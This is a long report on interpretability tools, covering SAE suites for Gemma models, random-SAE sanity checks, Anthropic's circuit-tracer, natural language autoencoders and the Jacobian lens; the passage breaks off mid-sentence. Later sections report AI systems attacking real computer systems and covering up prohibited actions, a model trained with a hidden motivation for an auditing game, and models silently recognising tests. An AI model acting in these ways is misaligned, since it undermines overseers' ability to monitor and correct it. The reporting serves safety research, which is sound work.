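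### How the team explained the release

The team addressed the March decision in one sentence of the announcement, saying it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs but still hoped the new ones would be useful to the community. This is consistent with its plan in March to keep using SAEs for exploration. McDougall and colleagues mostly reused the original suite's training methods, although the multi-layer tools required new engineering. They said they released the tools because of a surge in outside work with SAEs and transcoders, and wrote in their list of open problems that they were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

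The company blog post does not mention the deprioritisation or the team's doubts about how useful SAEs were. It describes the suite as a way to trace potential risks across the model's whole "brain", and the company hopes that researchers will use it to audit AI agents and develop protections against jailbreaks and hallucinations. The announcement says that Matryoshka training helps to reduce absorption, whereas the blog post says that it "resolves certain flaws" in the original.

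Those doubts had come from practical tests, but the technical paper contains no comparison of the new SAEs with a simple method on a practical task. McDougall and colleagues measured reconstruction, how often latents were active, how well a language model could describe them, and how compact the attribution graphs were. They acknowledged that researchers still had no agreed measure of SAE quality, and they listed comparisons with simple baselines among the problems outsiders might work on. In effect, the team left users to find out whether the new suite would do better than the old one on the kind of test that had raised the doubts.

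### What did not carry over from Gemma 2

A researcher who had spent a year with the original suite had to start again on Gemma 3. The two model families share only one size, 27B, and the original suite covered just a few layers of the Gemma 2 version. Gemma 3 4B has a different number of layers and wider activations than Gemma 2 2B, so neither the layer numbers nor the SAE weights correspond between the two. Each latent's number and written label are specific to one SAE file, so they don't carry over either.

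Findings from Gemma 2 are only hypotheses about Gemma 3. Google DeepMind had pointed to latents in Gemma 2 that are active when a prompt names a person or place the model has information about. Gemma 3 may well have similar latents, but a researcher would have to find them, check when they are active, and repeat any steering experiments. Researchers can still use the original suite to study Gemma 2, though it is an older and weaker model.

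The team did preserve some continuity within Gemma 3 by starting each chat SAE as a copy of the base-model SAE, so a latent in one has a direct counterpart in the other. Researchers can compare the two to see what changed between the base model and the chat model. If the team had trained the chat SAEs from scratch, researchers would have had to match the latents first, and many might have had no match.

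A later case shows how badly SAEs can perform without that extra training. An outside group had trained SAEs for the base version of Gemma 4 E4B, a model from the next family. atawfeek tried them on the chat version and reported in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* that they loaded and ran, but the variance they explained was −1,008 in layer 7, −268 in layer 21 and −69 in layer 35. On this measure, a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the average activation scores 0, so a score of −1,008 means the squared error was about 1,009 times the variance of the activations.

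Further training on about 25 million tokens per layer raised all three scores to between 0.81 and 0.87. That is little text for SAE training, so the base SAEs evidently still contained much that was useful. But the usual advice that SAEs transfer from base to chat models, based on tests of older models, would have been seriously misleading here.

### Suites for Gemma 4

*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon study of how models refuse dangerous biology requests, used Google's original suite of SAEs for its main results on Gemma 2. Google had not released SAEs for Gemma 4 by May 2026, when the participants needed them, so they had to train their own for Gemma 4 E2B. They also trained two small SAEs for Gemma 2, at least one of them on a graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. That SAE was trained on biology passages and had 6,144 latents, compared with at least 16,000 in Google's.

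Larger outside suites soon followed. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page lists one by the researcher David Chanin, dated June 2026. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* also includes SAEs for the much larger Gemma 4 31B. *gemma-loupe* (shaw, 2026) covers all 35 text layers of E2B, but shaw trained it only on English web text and left out the parts of the model that handle images and sound. In *60 Layers of Interpretability*, Kruger published SAEs for every layer of the 31B model, each with 43,008 latents. Two language models wrote labels for 50 latents per layer, or 3,000 of about 2.6 million.

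Outsiders can therefore provide basic coverage of a new model without waiting for its developer. However, none of these suites offers the full set of SAEs, transcoders and chat versions that Google provided for Gemma 3 in Gemma Scope 2, and they come from different people who used different training text and designs. *Many Are My Names* (August 2026), a study of the personas that a chat model can adopt, used Gemma 3 4B partly because it was among the most modern models with official SAEs.

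### Training code, teaching and maintenance

Google made it fairly easy to train a single SAE. Its landing page for the suite, by McDougall and colleagues, links to a tutorial notebook for training the same type of SAE in two common software frameworks, and to Mishax, the internal Google tool the team used to extract activations from Gemma 3. The page lists no complete system for training a whole suite. To do that, the team adapted its in-house code and split the weights of each multi-layer tool across many devices. An outsider could use the notebook to train an SAE on one layer of Gemma 4, but would have to build much more to reproduce a cross-layer transcoder.

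Outsiders did extend the original suite in one respect, by adding a newer SAE design. In *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, participants in MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, explain that they used leftover computing credit to train Matryoshka SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. People who work with Gemma 2 can therefore use this design without changing models, although the group had not tuned the settings carefully.

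Google DeepMind said that ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, would replace the 2024 SAEs with the Gemma 3 SAEs from McDougall and colleagues' suite. The new suite's Neuronpedia demonstration still directs beginners to the original Gemma Scope demonstration, because the original has more introductory content.

Callum McDougall seems to be largely responsible for Gemma Scope 2. He led the project, did most of the work, and is the only contact on the download pages. On Google's page for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, the example code tries to load an SAE at layer 12 from a folder that should contain only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, so anyone who copies it will probably get an error. The mistake would take a minute to correct once someone noticed it.

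Five of the ten people who wrote the first technical paper (Lieberum et al.) are not listed as authors on the second: Lewis Smith, Nicolas Sonnerat, Vikrant Varma, Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah. Their absence does not mean they left Google. The second paper credits Smith with the original tutorial and Varma with part of the training code, and Shah was publicly defending the team's approach in December 2025. It is unclear how many of the five still work on SAEs.

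### Outside use since March 2025

Download figures are little help in measuring use. The host, Hugging Face, does not track downloads for McDougall and colleagues' landing page, which contains no weights. Likes are a poor substitute, because people can like a page without using the files or use the files without liking the page. Lieberum and colleagues' landing page had 162 likes in May 2025, about ten months after the original release, and McDougall and colleagues' had 70 in March 2026, about three months after theirs.

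Citation counts overstate use because many papers cite a suite without using it. Counting the papers that load the weights is a better measure. Nine such papers from April to November 2026, which are not a complete count, show that both suites were still in use. Five used the original suite, which was then about two years old, and six used Gemma Scope 2, including two that used both.

Most of these papers study SAEs themselves. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether latents' automatic labels still hold when the text's language, script or wording changes. It uses standard public SAEs and labels because practitioners rely on them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies whether the set of latents active together is stable. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines whether the model needs latents that respond to just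 one token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies how a few exceptionally large activations affect reconstruction scores. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a new training method and uses the original Gemma Scope at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B as one comparison.

The original files are particularly useful for that last purpose. The paper gives the exact folder for each SAE, so another group can load the same weights and repeat the comparison. An SAE can work as a fixed reference even if Google never improves or maintains it, as long as the file and the model remain available.

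The other four papers use the SAEs to study models. Two are the studies of refusals and personas. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to examine what changes inside a model during further training on examples. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses SAEs from all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B to detect hallucinations, the kind of many-layer study that the original release was meant to make possible.

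Even using finished SAEs on that scale takes considerable hardware. Each SAE in *HalluSAE* has 131,072 latents and about 940 million parameters, so the 42 together have about 39 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model. The researchers used eight graphics cards and loaded the SAEs one layer at a time. Google had already done the training, which would have taken far more computing power, but most students still don't have this much hardware at home.

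### Medical SAEs as an alternative

In August 2025, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby asked in *Resurrecting the Salmon* whether a general-purpose SAE uses too many of its latents on common patterns that don't matter to a specialist. They trained SAEs on medical text for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, copying the design and many of the training settings behind Gemma Scope. These SAEs did better than the original suite, which was one of the more useful results for people outside Google.

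Their dataset had about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. Google had used 4 billion tokens to train each SAE of the smallest standard size, about 80 times as many. At similar sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Google's. The researchers also found latents with clear clinical meanings, such as one for infectious mononucleosis.

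They then examined the SAEs' error, x − x̂. If a linear formula can predict much of this error from x, the SAE has probably missed directions it could have learned. The medical SAEs' error was less predictable in this way, which suggests that they had captured more of the structure an SAE can represent.

The result is encouraging but narrow. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and the researchers put all the data in one format. Some of the advantage may come from learning what exam questions look like. A hospital that wants to study how a model uses doctors' notes would need to test the SAEs on such notes. The comparison also measures only description, not whether doctors or safety researchers could do anything better with the latents.

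Still, a group interested in one subject may get more from training its own SAE than from downloading a general one. O'Neill and colleagues suggested that the field should question the effort to build ever larger general-purpose SAEs. Google continued that effort with its second suite four months later, although it also published a notebook that makes the specialised approach easier. Google's SAEs gave O'Neill and colleagues a valuable baseline, since they would otherwise have had to train the general-purpose SAEs as well.

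### Comparisons with random SAEs

In February 2026 a group of researchers mostly based in Russia published a more basic challenge, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). It examined whether the standard scores can be used to distinguish a good SAE from one whose main parts are random. The first version became known for its finding that SAEs recovered only 9% of the features in a synthetic test, and an early summary of the paper concluded that SAEs do not reliably break down a network's internals. The revised version, listed in the programme of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, makes a narrower claim.

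Nobody knows a real model's true concepts, so the synthetic test uses made-up ones. The researchers generated 3,200 random directions, each a list of 100 numbers, to serve as the true features. To create an artificial activation, they picked about 20 features at random, gave each a strength and added them up. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, setting each to have the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. They then checked how closely the nearest latent matched each true feature.

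In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four types, including the JumpReLU design that Google uses, explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these three, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a group of tokens, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, which fixes the number for every token, recovered 99.9%. This shows that the features could be recovered, so the other three types had reconstructed the same data in a different way.

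In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. One of these three, the Matryoshka type, whose loss Google adopted for Gemma Scope 2, found a few more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common.

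The synthetic data differs from a language model's activations in two ways that could matter. Its features occur independently, whereas real concepts tend to occur together. It is also more crowded, with about 20 active features sharing 100 numbers, compared with 160 active latents sharing 2,304 in the SAEs that the researchers later trained on Gemma 2 2B. The test shows that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well without finding the features that produced it, but it doesn't measure what percentage of Gemma's concepts an SAE finds.

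For the second part of the study, the researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three versions whose training was restricted. One kept its decoder directions, which the SAE adds up to rebuild an activation, at their random starting values. Another let those directions change only slightly. The third kept random encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active, and learned only the thresholds and the decoder.

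They scored all four on standard measures. For probing, they picked the one latent that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and counted how often it was right. Guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its belief that Parisians speak French. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

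| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE with the nearly random decoder also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The score measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to predict when the latent will be active. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that passing the usual tests is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

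They also wrote that the handicapped SAEs "match" the trained ones, which is too strong. Across 30 comparisons on the two models, with three training runs each, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Training clearly helps, but it helps surprisingly little on some measures that people had used as evidence that SAEs discover a model's concepts.

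The handicapped SAEs are also only partly random. In two of the three, the encoder was still trained, so the SAE could learn when each latent should be active. Interpretability and probing scores depend on this. In the third, the encoder was random, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, and probing was also worse.

Even the nearly fixed decoder had some freedom. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If r is the random start and u is a useful direction at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

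d = 0.8r + 0.6u

This keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with r but also has a similarity of 0.6 with u. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculated that a nearly fixed direction has almost no chance of lining up closely with a true feature, but a partial match is easy. When they tested a stricter minimum similarity of 0.95, which limits the useful part of d to about 0.31, the scores fell only modestly, to 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for causal editing. Partial matches therefore explain some of the good performance, but probably not all.

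The researchers trained their own SAEs instead of testing Google's. They used the same Gemma 2 2B model and, in part of the study, the same JumpReLU design, so the results are relevant to Gemma Scope. But they trained on 500 million tokens, an eighth of what Google used for its smallest standard SAEs, and allowed 80 to 320 active latents, while Google recommends 30 to 60 for Gemma Scope 2. With fewer active latents, an SAE has fewer directions to combine, so random directions might do worse. The study did not test transcoders. The researchers described it as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method.

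*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a 2026 ICLR paper, also supports that criticism. It randomised the language model rather than the SAEs, and found that SAEs trained on models that had learned nothing often got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. A latent can respond to a recognisable kind of text simply because the text itself has patterns.

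### What happens to earlier results

Rerunning an old experiment on the unchanged Gemma Scope files should give the same numbers, but some of those numbers are now weaker evidence. For example, a paper may have identified a concept in Gemma 2 because one latent had a convincing label and a high interpretability score, but a partly random SAE might have supplied a latent with an equally good score. McDougall and colleagues' own evaluation of Gemma Scope 2 is also weaker evidence, because it relied heavily on reconstruction and automatic interpretability.

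A few tokens can also dominate reconstruction scores. When atawfeek tested the outside Gemma 4 SAEs on the base model they were made for, the worst 0.1% of tokens accounted for 88% of the squared error in layer 7. The SAE explained 19% of the variance with those tokens included and 90% without them. An earlier check on seven short texts had missed this. Two papers could therefore report very different scores for the same SAE just because one used longer texts.

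Results that researchers confirmed in some other way are safer. For example, Smith and colleagues discovered that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they checked this by reading the data. That finding holds whether or not the latent represents a real concept inside Gemma. Their March 2025 comparison with dense probes is also safe, because it measured performance on new prompts and did not assume that the latents meant anything.

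Steering experiments fall somewhere in between. If strengthening a latent changes the model's behaviour, the direction clearly has an effect, but the causal-editing results show that partly random directions can have effects too. The experiments lack a comparison with a random or partly random SAE that has the same number of latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one high-end graphics card, so many groups could run that check on a published result. This is possible for Gemma 2 only because the model and the original SAEs are still available.

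## Anthropic's circuit tracer and its 2026 change of priorities

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders can run its interpretability tools only on other companies' open models. The best-known of these tools, the circuit-tracer library, draws attribution graphs for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Eighteen months after releasing the library, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from the long-term research programme behind the tool.

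### PySvelte and other reference code

Anthropic published PySvelte in 2021. Researchers could use it to build interactive diagrams with web technology and display them from Python, the language most of them use to train and study models. The public version included one example, a diagram of attention patterns.

Anthropic warns in capital letters on the page for *PySvelte* that the library is "totally unsupported" and that many features need a configuration file that users must write themselves. Anthropic made the repository read-only on 23 December 2021. Neel Nanda made a copy, but it still needed a separate web toolkit and a compilation step, which made it hard to install in services such as Colab. Another developer who worked on the copy decided to simplify it.

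Anthropic has released later tools on similar terms. It labels *headvis*, a viewer for attention heads, a reference implementation, meaning code that shows how a method works. The company does not maintain it or accept contributions, and does not commit to fixing even security problems. These terms are at least clear, whereas users of OpenAI's Transformer Debugger had to work out from unanswered bug reports that nobody was maintaining it.

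### How circuit-tracer builds a graph

Anthropic announced circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic as mentors. At the time, there was no public code for the method Anthropic had used to draw attribution graphs of Claude. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that their software needs only a prompt, whereas earlier software for finding circuits needed a dataset and a measure of the behaviour in question.

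The user loads a model and a transcoder for each layer. The software runs the prompt, records which latents are active, and chooses which outputs to explain. It selects the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

It then holds fixed the attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep the model's activations in a normal range, which makes the direct links between latents linear. Because of this, a single backward pass, the calculation used in training to measure how each part of a network affects a result, gives the exact direct effect of everything earlier in the network on one chosen latent. The software repeats this for each latent and output in the graph.

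The graph also includes error nodes, which supply whatever each transcoder's prediction missed, so that the effects add up to what the model computed. But nobody can interpret an error node, so a graph explains very little when most of the influence comes from error nodes.

The full graph has far too many links to read. To prune it, circuit-tracer uses a method that Ameisen's group had developed for Claude. It takes the absolute size of every link and divides it by the total for all links into the same node, so the shares entering each node add up to 1. Let A be the table of these shares, with a row for each node that links enter and a column for each node that they leave, and let w list the probabilities of the chosen outputs. The influence of every node on those outputs is then

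w(A + A² + A³ + …)

A covers direct links, A² covers routes that pass through one other node, and so on. Suppose "Austin" is the only output. If a "Texas" latent supplies 60% of the input to "Austin", and the token "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", "Dallas" has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by that route. The software keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for a share of the total chosen by the user, then prunes the links in the same way. Hanna and colleagues' example code uses 80% for nodes and 95% for links.

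A person still has to read the remaining latents, group the ones that seem to have the same function, and test the result. Hanna and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a group of "Texas" latents between "Dallas" and "Austin", and a matching "California" group for a prompt about Oakland. On a reworded version of the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activity of the "Texas" latents by −4 and set the "California" latents to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%.

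This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step toward the answer. The graph cannot show why the model attended to "Dallas", because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues say that combining many graphs into an account of a whole task is an unsolved problem.

### Supported models and upkeep

Hanna and colleagues got their first transcoders for Gemma 2 2B from Google DeepMind's original Gemma Scope. They trained their own for Llama 3.2 1B and for Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also trained cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Earlier open-source work on circuits of this kind had only covered models of up to about 2 billion parameters.

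A set of transcoders is often much larger than the model it describes. The library therefore leaves the decoder half of each transcoder on disk until a calculation needs it, and Gemma 2 2B fits on the free graphics cards in Colab. People can also make graphs for Gemma 2 2B or Qwen 3 4B on Neuronpedia without writing code. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes this as the site's first collaboration with Anthropic.

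The library depends on other people's software to access a model's activations. By default it uses TransformerLens, which supports only the models its developers have added. It can also use NNsight, which works with any language model on Hugging Face but is slower. Hanna and colleagues still called the library's use of NNsight experimental. To add a model, someone has to train a transcoder for every layer, collect the passages that most activate each latent, and upload everything in the right format.

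Hanna and colleagues hoped that "a healthy community of contributors" would keep the library up to date, and people outside Anthropic have done some of the upkeep. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and other NNsight developers helped connect it to their own library. Version 0.3.1, which added support for Gemma 3, credits Hanna, Fiotto-Kaufman and David Chanin. In August 2026 or later, Neuronpedia still had the circuit tracer on its main menu and marked it as updated. It is less clear how much developers were working on the main code by then.

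Anyone installing the library should check which copy they are getting. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the page for a package called circuit-tracer on Python's main software index, recommends the usual one-line installation command but lists the source code under an account called Caerii. Hanna and colleagues publish theirs under safety-research. The copy may be good, but fixes to one version will not automatically reach the other.

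### What outsiders can check about closed Claude models

The Dallas experiment came from Anthropic's earlier work on closed models. In 2024 the company published descriptions of SAE latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, and in 2025 it published circuits from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It released examples, labels and interactive diagrams, but not the models or the SAEs and transcoders behind the results. It stopped offering Claude 3 Sonnet to customers in July 2025 and has since retired Claude 3.5 Haiku.

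Retiring these Claude models affected outsiders less than retiring the OpenAI models behind the neuron explainer, because customers had only ever received text from the Claude models. They could ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but they could never check whether a "Texas" latent was active. Now they can't get the model's answer either, so they have only Anthropic's diagrams and whatever they can find in other models.

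Finding the same intermediate step in Gemma 2 2B makes the claim about Claude more believable, but it isn't a replication, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. For the same reason, failing to find the step in Gemma would not have refuted the claim.

Anthropic's researchers can keep using models and tools that outsiders cannot. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly until the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm. Accuracy then fell to 48.1%, about chance. Weakening a single refusal latent raised it to 93%. Outsiders could try similar questions on an open model but could not test that latent.

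Published descriptions are also a weaker substitute for the weights than they look. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found two latents in a Claude model that were active on similar passages about the colour green and promoted similar words. When they asked the model what colour grass is, suppressing one latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent was about the codes that programmers use for colours, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for green's code.

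The researchers separated such lookalikes by examining which later latents each one connects to, information that comes from the transcoder's weights. They then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent would change the model's answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. The score was the average position of the right one, from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so random ranking would score 0.5:

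| Information about each latent | Average position |
|---|---|
| Passages on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the later latents it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The test was small, with only ten groups, but Opus did little better than chance when it had only passages and promoted words, which are what a latent's public page usually contains. Someone with the transcoder can look up the connections, but a reader of Anthropic's published examples from a closed model can see only the connections the company chose to show.

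### The December 2026 update

Lindsey (2026) announced the change in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. The team's main aim had been to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had already largely moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

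Much of the argument is about demand. Companies monitor their models mainly by reading what they write, including their reasoning, and Lindsey expects this to catch fewer problems as models do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations could catch some of the problems that reading the text misses.

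Anthropic's interpretability researchers had also put a lot of work into finding out why Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. One such incident happened during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. An investigator may need to know, for example, whether a model recognised that a target was real, and the model's written output may not be enough to tell.

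The older programme had also struggled to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while tools that translate activations into text were working well enough for Anthropic to build production monitors on them. Lindsey cautioned that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team is now concentrating on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It is continuing some basic research on how models reason and generalise, but explaining all of a model's mechanisms is no longer its main goal.

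The result resembles Google DeepMind's shift a year earlier, but Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgent new work than with disappointing SAE results. The team had also continued using SAEs and attribution graphs through 2026. Goel, Kauvar and Turner's study of the green latents is from May of that year.

In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) wrote in *Circuits Updates* that SAEs were a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour but unwieldy to use on transcripts. An ordinary SAE produces a separate list of active latents for every token. With 50 active latents per token, a 500-token reply gives 25,000 entries to read, many of them about grammar or particular words.

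To solve this, they averaged the activations over a whole conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages, so the same reply gives only 50 entries. They tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B, using an example where the model answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active latents in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the top latent in the new one was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

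Averaging loses detail. Using the latents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the new SAE, compared with 95% with the ordinary one. But it preferred the new SAE's latents as a full description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. This trade-off may be worthwhile for someone searching long transcripts for misbehaviour.

The change of priorities does not affect the transcoders that people have already downloaded. It may affect which models circuit-tracer supports in future, because most of its transcoders came from Hanna and Piotrowski's work in Anthropic's programme. When researchers move to newer open models, somebody will have to pay to train new transcoders for them.

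### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the method on 7 May. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is a piece of text:

activation h → text t → reconstructed activation ĥ

One modified copy of the language model, the verbaliser, takes h and writes t. A second, the reconstructor, produces ĥ from t alone. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. Researchers would adjust an SAE by tracing the error back through it, but they can't trace the error through t to the verbaliser, because t consists of separate words. They use reinforcement learning instead. The verbaliser writes different descriptions, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

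OpenAI's neuron explainer scored its descriptions in a similar way, but the verbaliser receives the activation itself and improves through training. Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing worked on both. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) lists Anthropic as the only affiliation, so Mossing had apparently moved there from OpenAI by May 2026.

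The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that reconstructs activations well but means something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, and they checked their main findings with other methods.

The most useful test was an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and auditors had to identify the motivation. In earlier games, interpretability tools had helped mainly by leading auditors to the training data responsible, but this time the auditors had no access to that data. They succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even when they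 had other interpretability tools.

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognised a test without saying so. The descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in 16% of runs of another test that gave Claude the chance to take destructive actions while programming. They showed them in under 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The difference suggests that NLAs do not produce these signs indiscriminately. The exact percentages are less certain because NLA descriptions also contain false details. One described a passage as containing a phrase about a white jacket that was not there.

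A reader can catch that sort of mistake by looking at the passage. False statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them in other ways. The computation required also limits the use of NLAs. If an NLA generates 300 tokens for each activation, covering one layer for a 10,000-token transcript takes 3 million tokens.

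Anthropic released the training code for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), along with trained NLAs for several open models. A commenter in instagraham's discussion thread on *Natural Language Autoencoders* listed the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that Neuronpedia offers free access to the Gemma 27B and Llama versions, limited to 120 requests an hour of at most 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour. That is enough to try the method and run small experiments. They also invited people to contribute NLAs for other models and improvements to the code.

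The training code and weights are hosted under kitft, apparently Kit Fraser-Taliente's personal account, rather than Anthropic's. Outside contributors may find it easier to work with one researcher than with a company, but future access could depend on that researcher keeping the account and answering messages. Copies elsewhere would reduce this risk, although files this large are expensive to store.

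Lin and Chanin found an unexpected way to label SAE latents using NLAs. They gave the verbaliser the direction of an SAE latent from Gemma 3 27B, as though it were an activation, and sometimes got a sensible label. This could be cheaper than having a leading commercial model read dozens of passages to label the latent. They called the experiment "super unscientific" and did not know why it worked.

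### The Jacobian lens

Two months later, Anthropic released a way to read activations that takes much less compute. *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026) dates the research paper, by Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, to 6 July. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, ranks the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, even if the model never says them.

A model's last step multiplies the final layer's activation by a table that gives every word in its vocabulary a score. An older technique, the logit lens, applies that table directly to an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. The J-lens first estimates what those layers would do. The code's introductory page, *jacobian-lens*, gives the formula, where h is an activation in layer l:

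lens(h) = unembed(J h), with J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J is a table that records how much each number in the final activation changes, on average, when each number in layer l changes slightly. "Unembed" is the table the model uses to score words. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and raising the first number in layer l by 0.1 raises the second number in the final layer by 0.2 and leaves the first unchanged. Suppose also that the second number in layer l has no effect. J then converts the activation (1, 0) into (0, 2). If the model scores the word "nose" by the second number, "nose" will be near the top of the list.

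In the demonstration, the prompt is a face made of keyboard characters. At the character for the nose, the lens shows the word "nose" in the middle layers, although the prompt doesn't contain that word.

The lens is small compared with an SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, J would have 2,304 × 2,304 = 5,308,416 numbers per layer, about a fourteenth of the parameters in the smallest standard Gemma Scope SAE. Anthropic's researchers fitted their lenses on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 128,000 tokens, while Google used 4 billion tokens for each of those SAEs. The difference in computing power is proportionally smaller, because calculating J takes many backward passes for each passage. But according to *jacobian-lens*, about 100 passages are enough for a usable lens.

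This makes the J-lens easier to keep current than most earlier tools. Like an SAE, a lens fits only one model, but a small research group can make another when a new model comes out. Anthropic released the code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. It marked the code as unmaintained and closed to contributions, but the licence allows people to adapt it.

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* shows how well this can work. Before fitting lenses for Olmo 3 7B, its developer wrote code that reproduced a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9984 between the two versions' directions for 12 test words. The match depended on details such as which layer to treat as the last, which tokens to skip and how to average over passages of different lengths. For a method this simple, a precise record of those choices may be more useful to outsiders than years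 of maintenance.

Anthropic also invited commentaries on the paper from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda, who reproduced some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, accepted the main claims. Its author expected the lens to be useful but limited in practice, and thought it would help investigators form hypotheses about strange behaviour. Those hypotheses would still need testing, especially because the lens gives isolated words and uses one average for a computation that varies from prompt to prompt.

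### The J++ lens

Anthropic had an improved version by October. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the J-lens's errors to the average, which gives equal weight to every token position even though a few positions produce very inaccurate estimates. If four positions give 2, 2, 2 and −10 for one entry in J, the average is −1, although three of the four estimates are 2.

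The J++ lens groups similar activations into clusters and estimates a separate table for each. It then combines them with learned weights:

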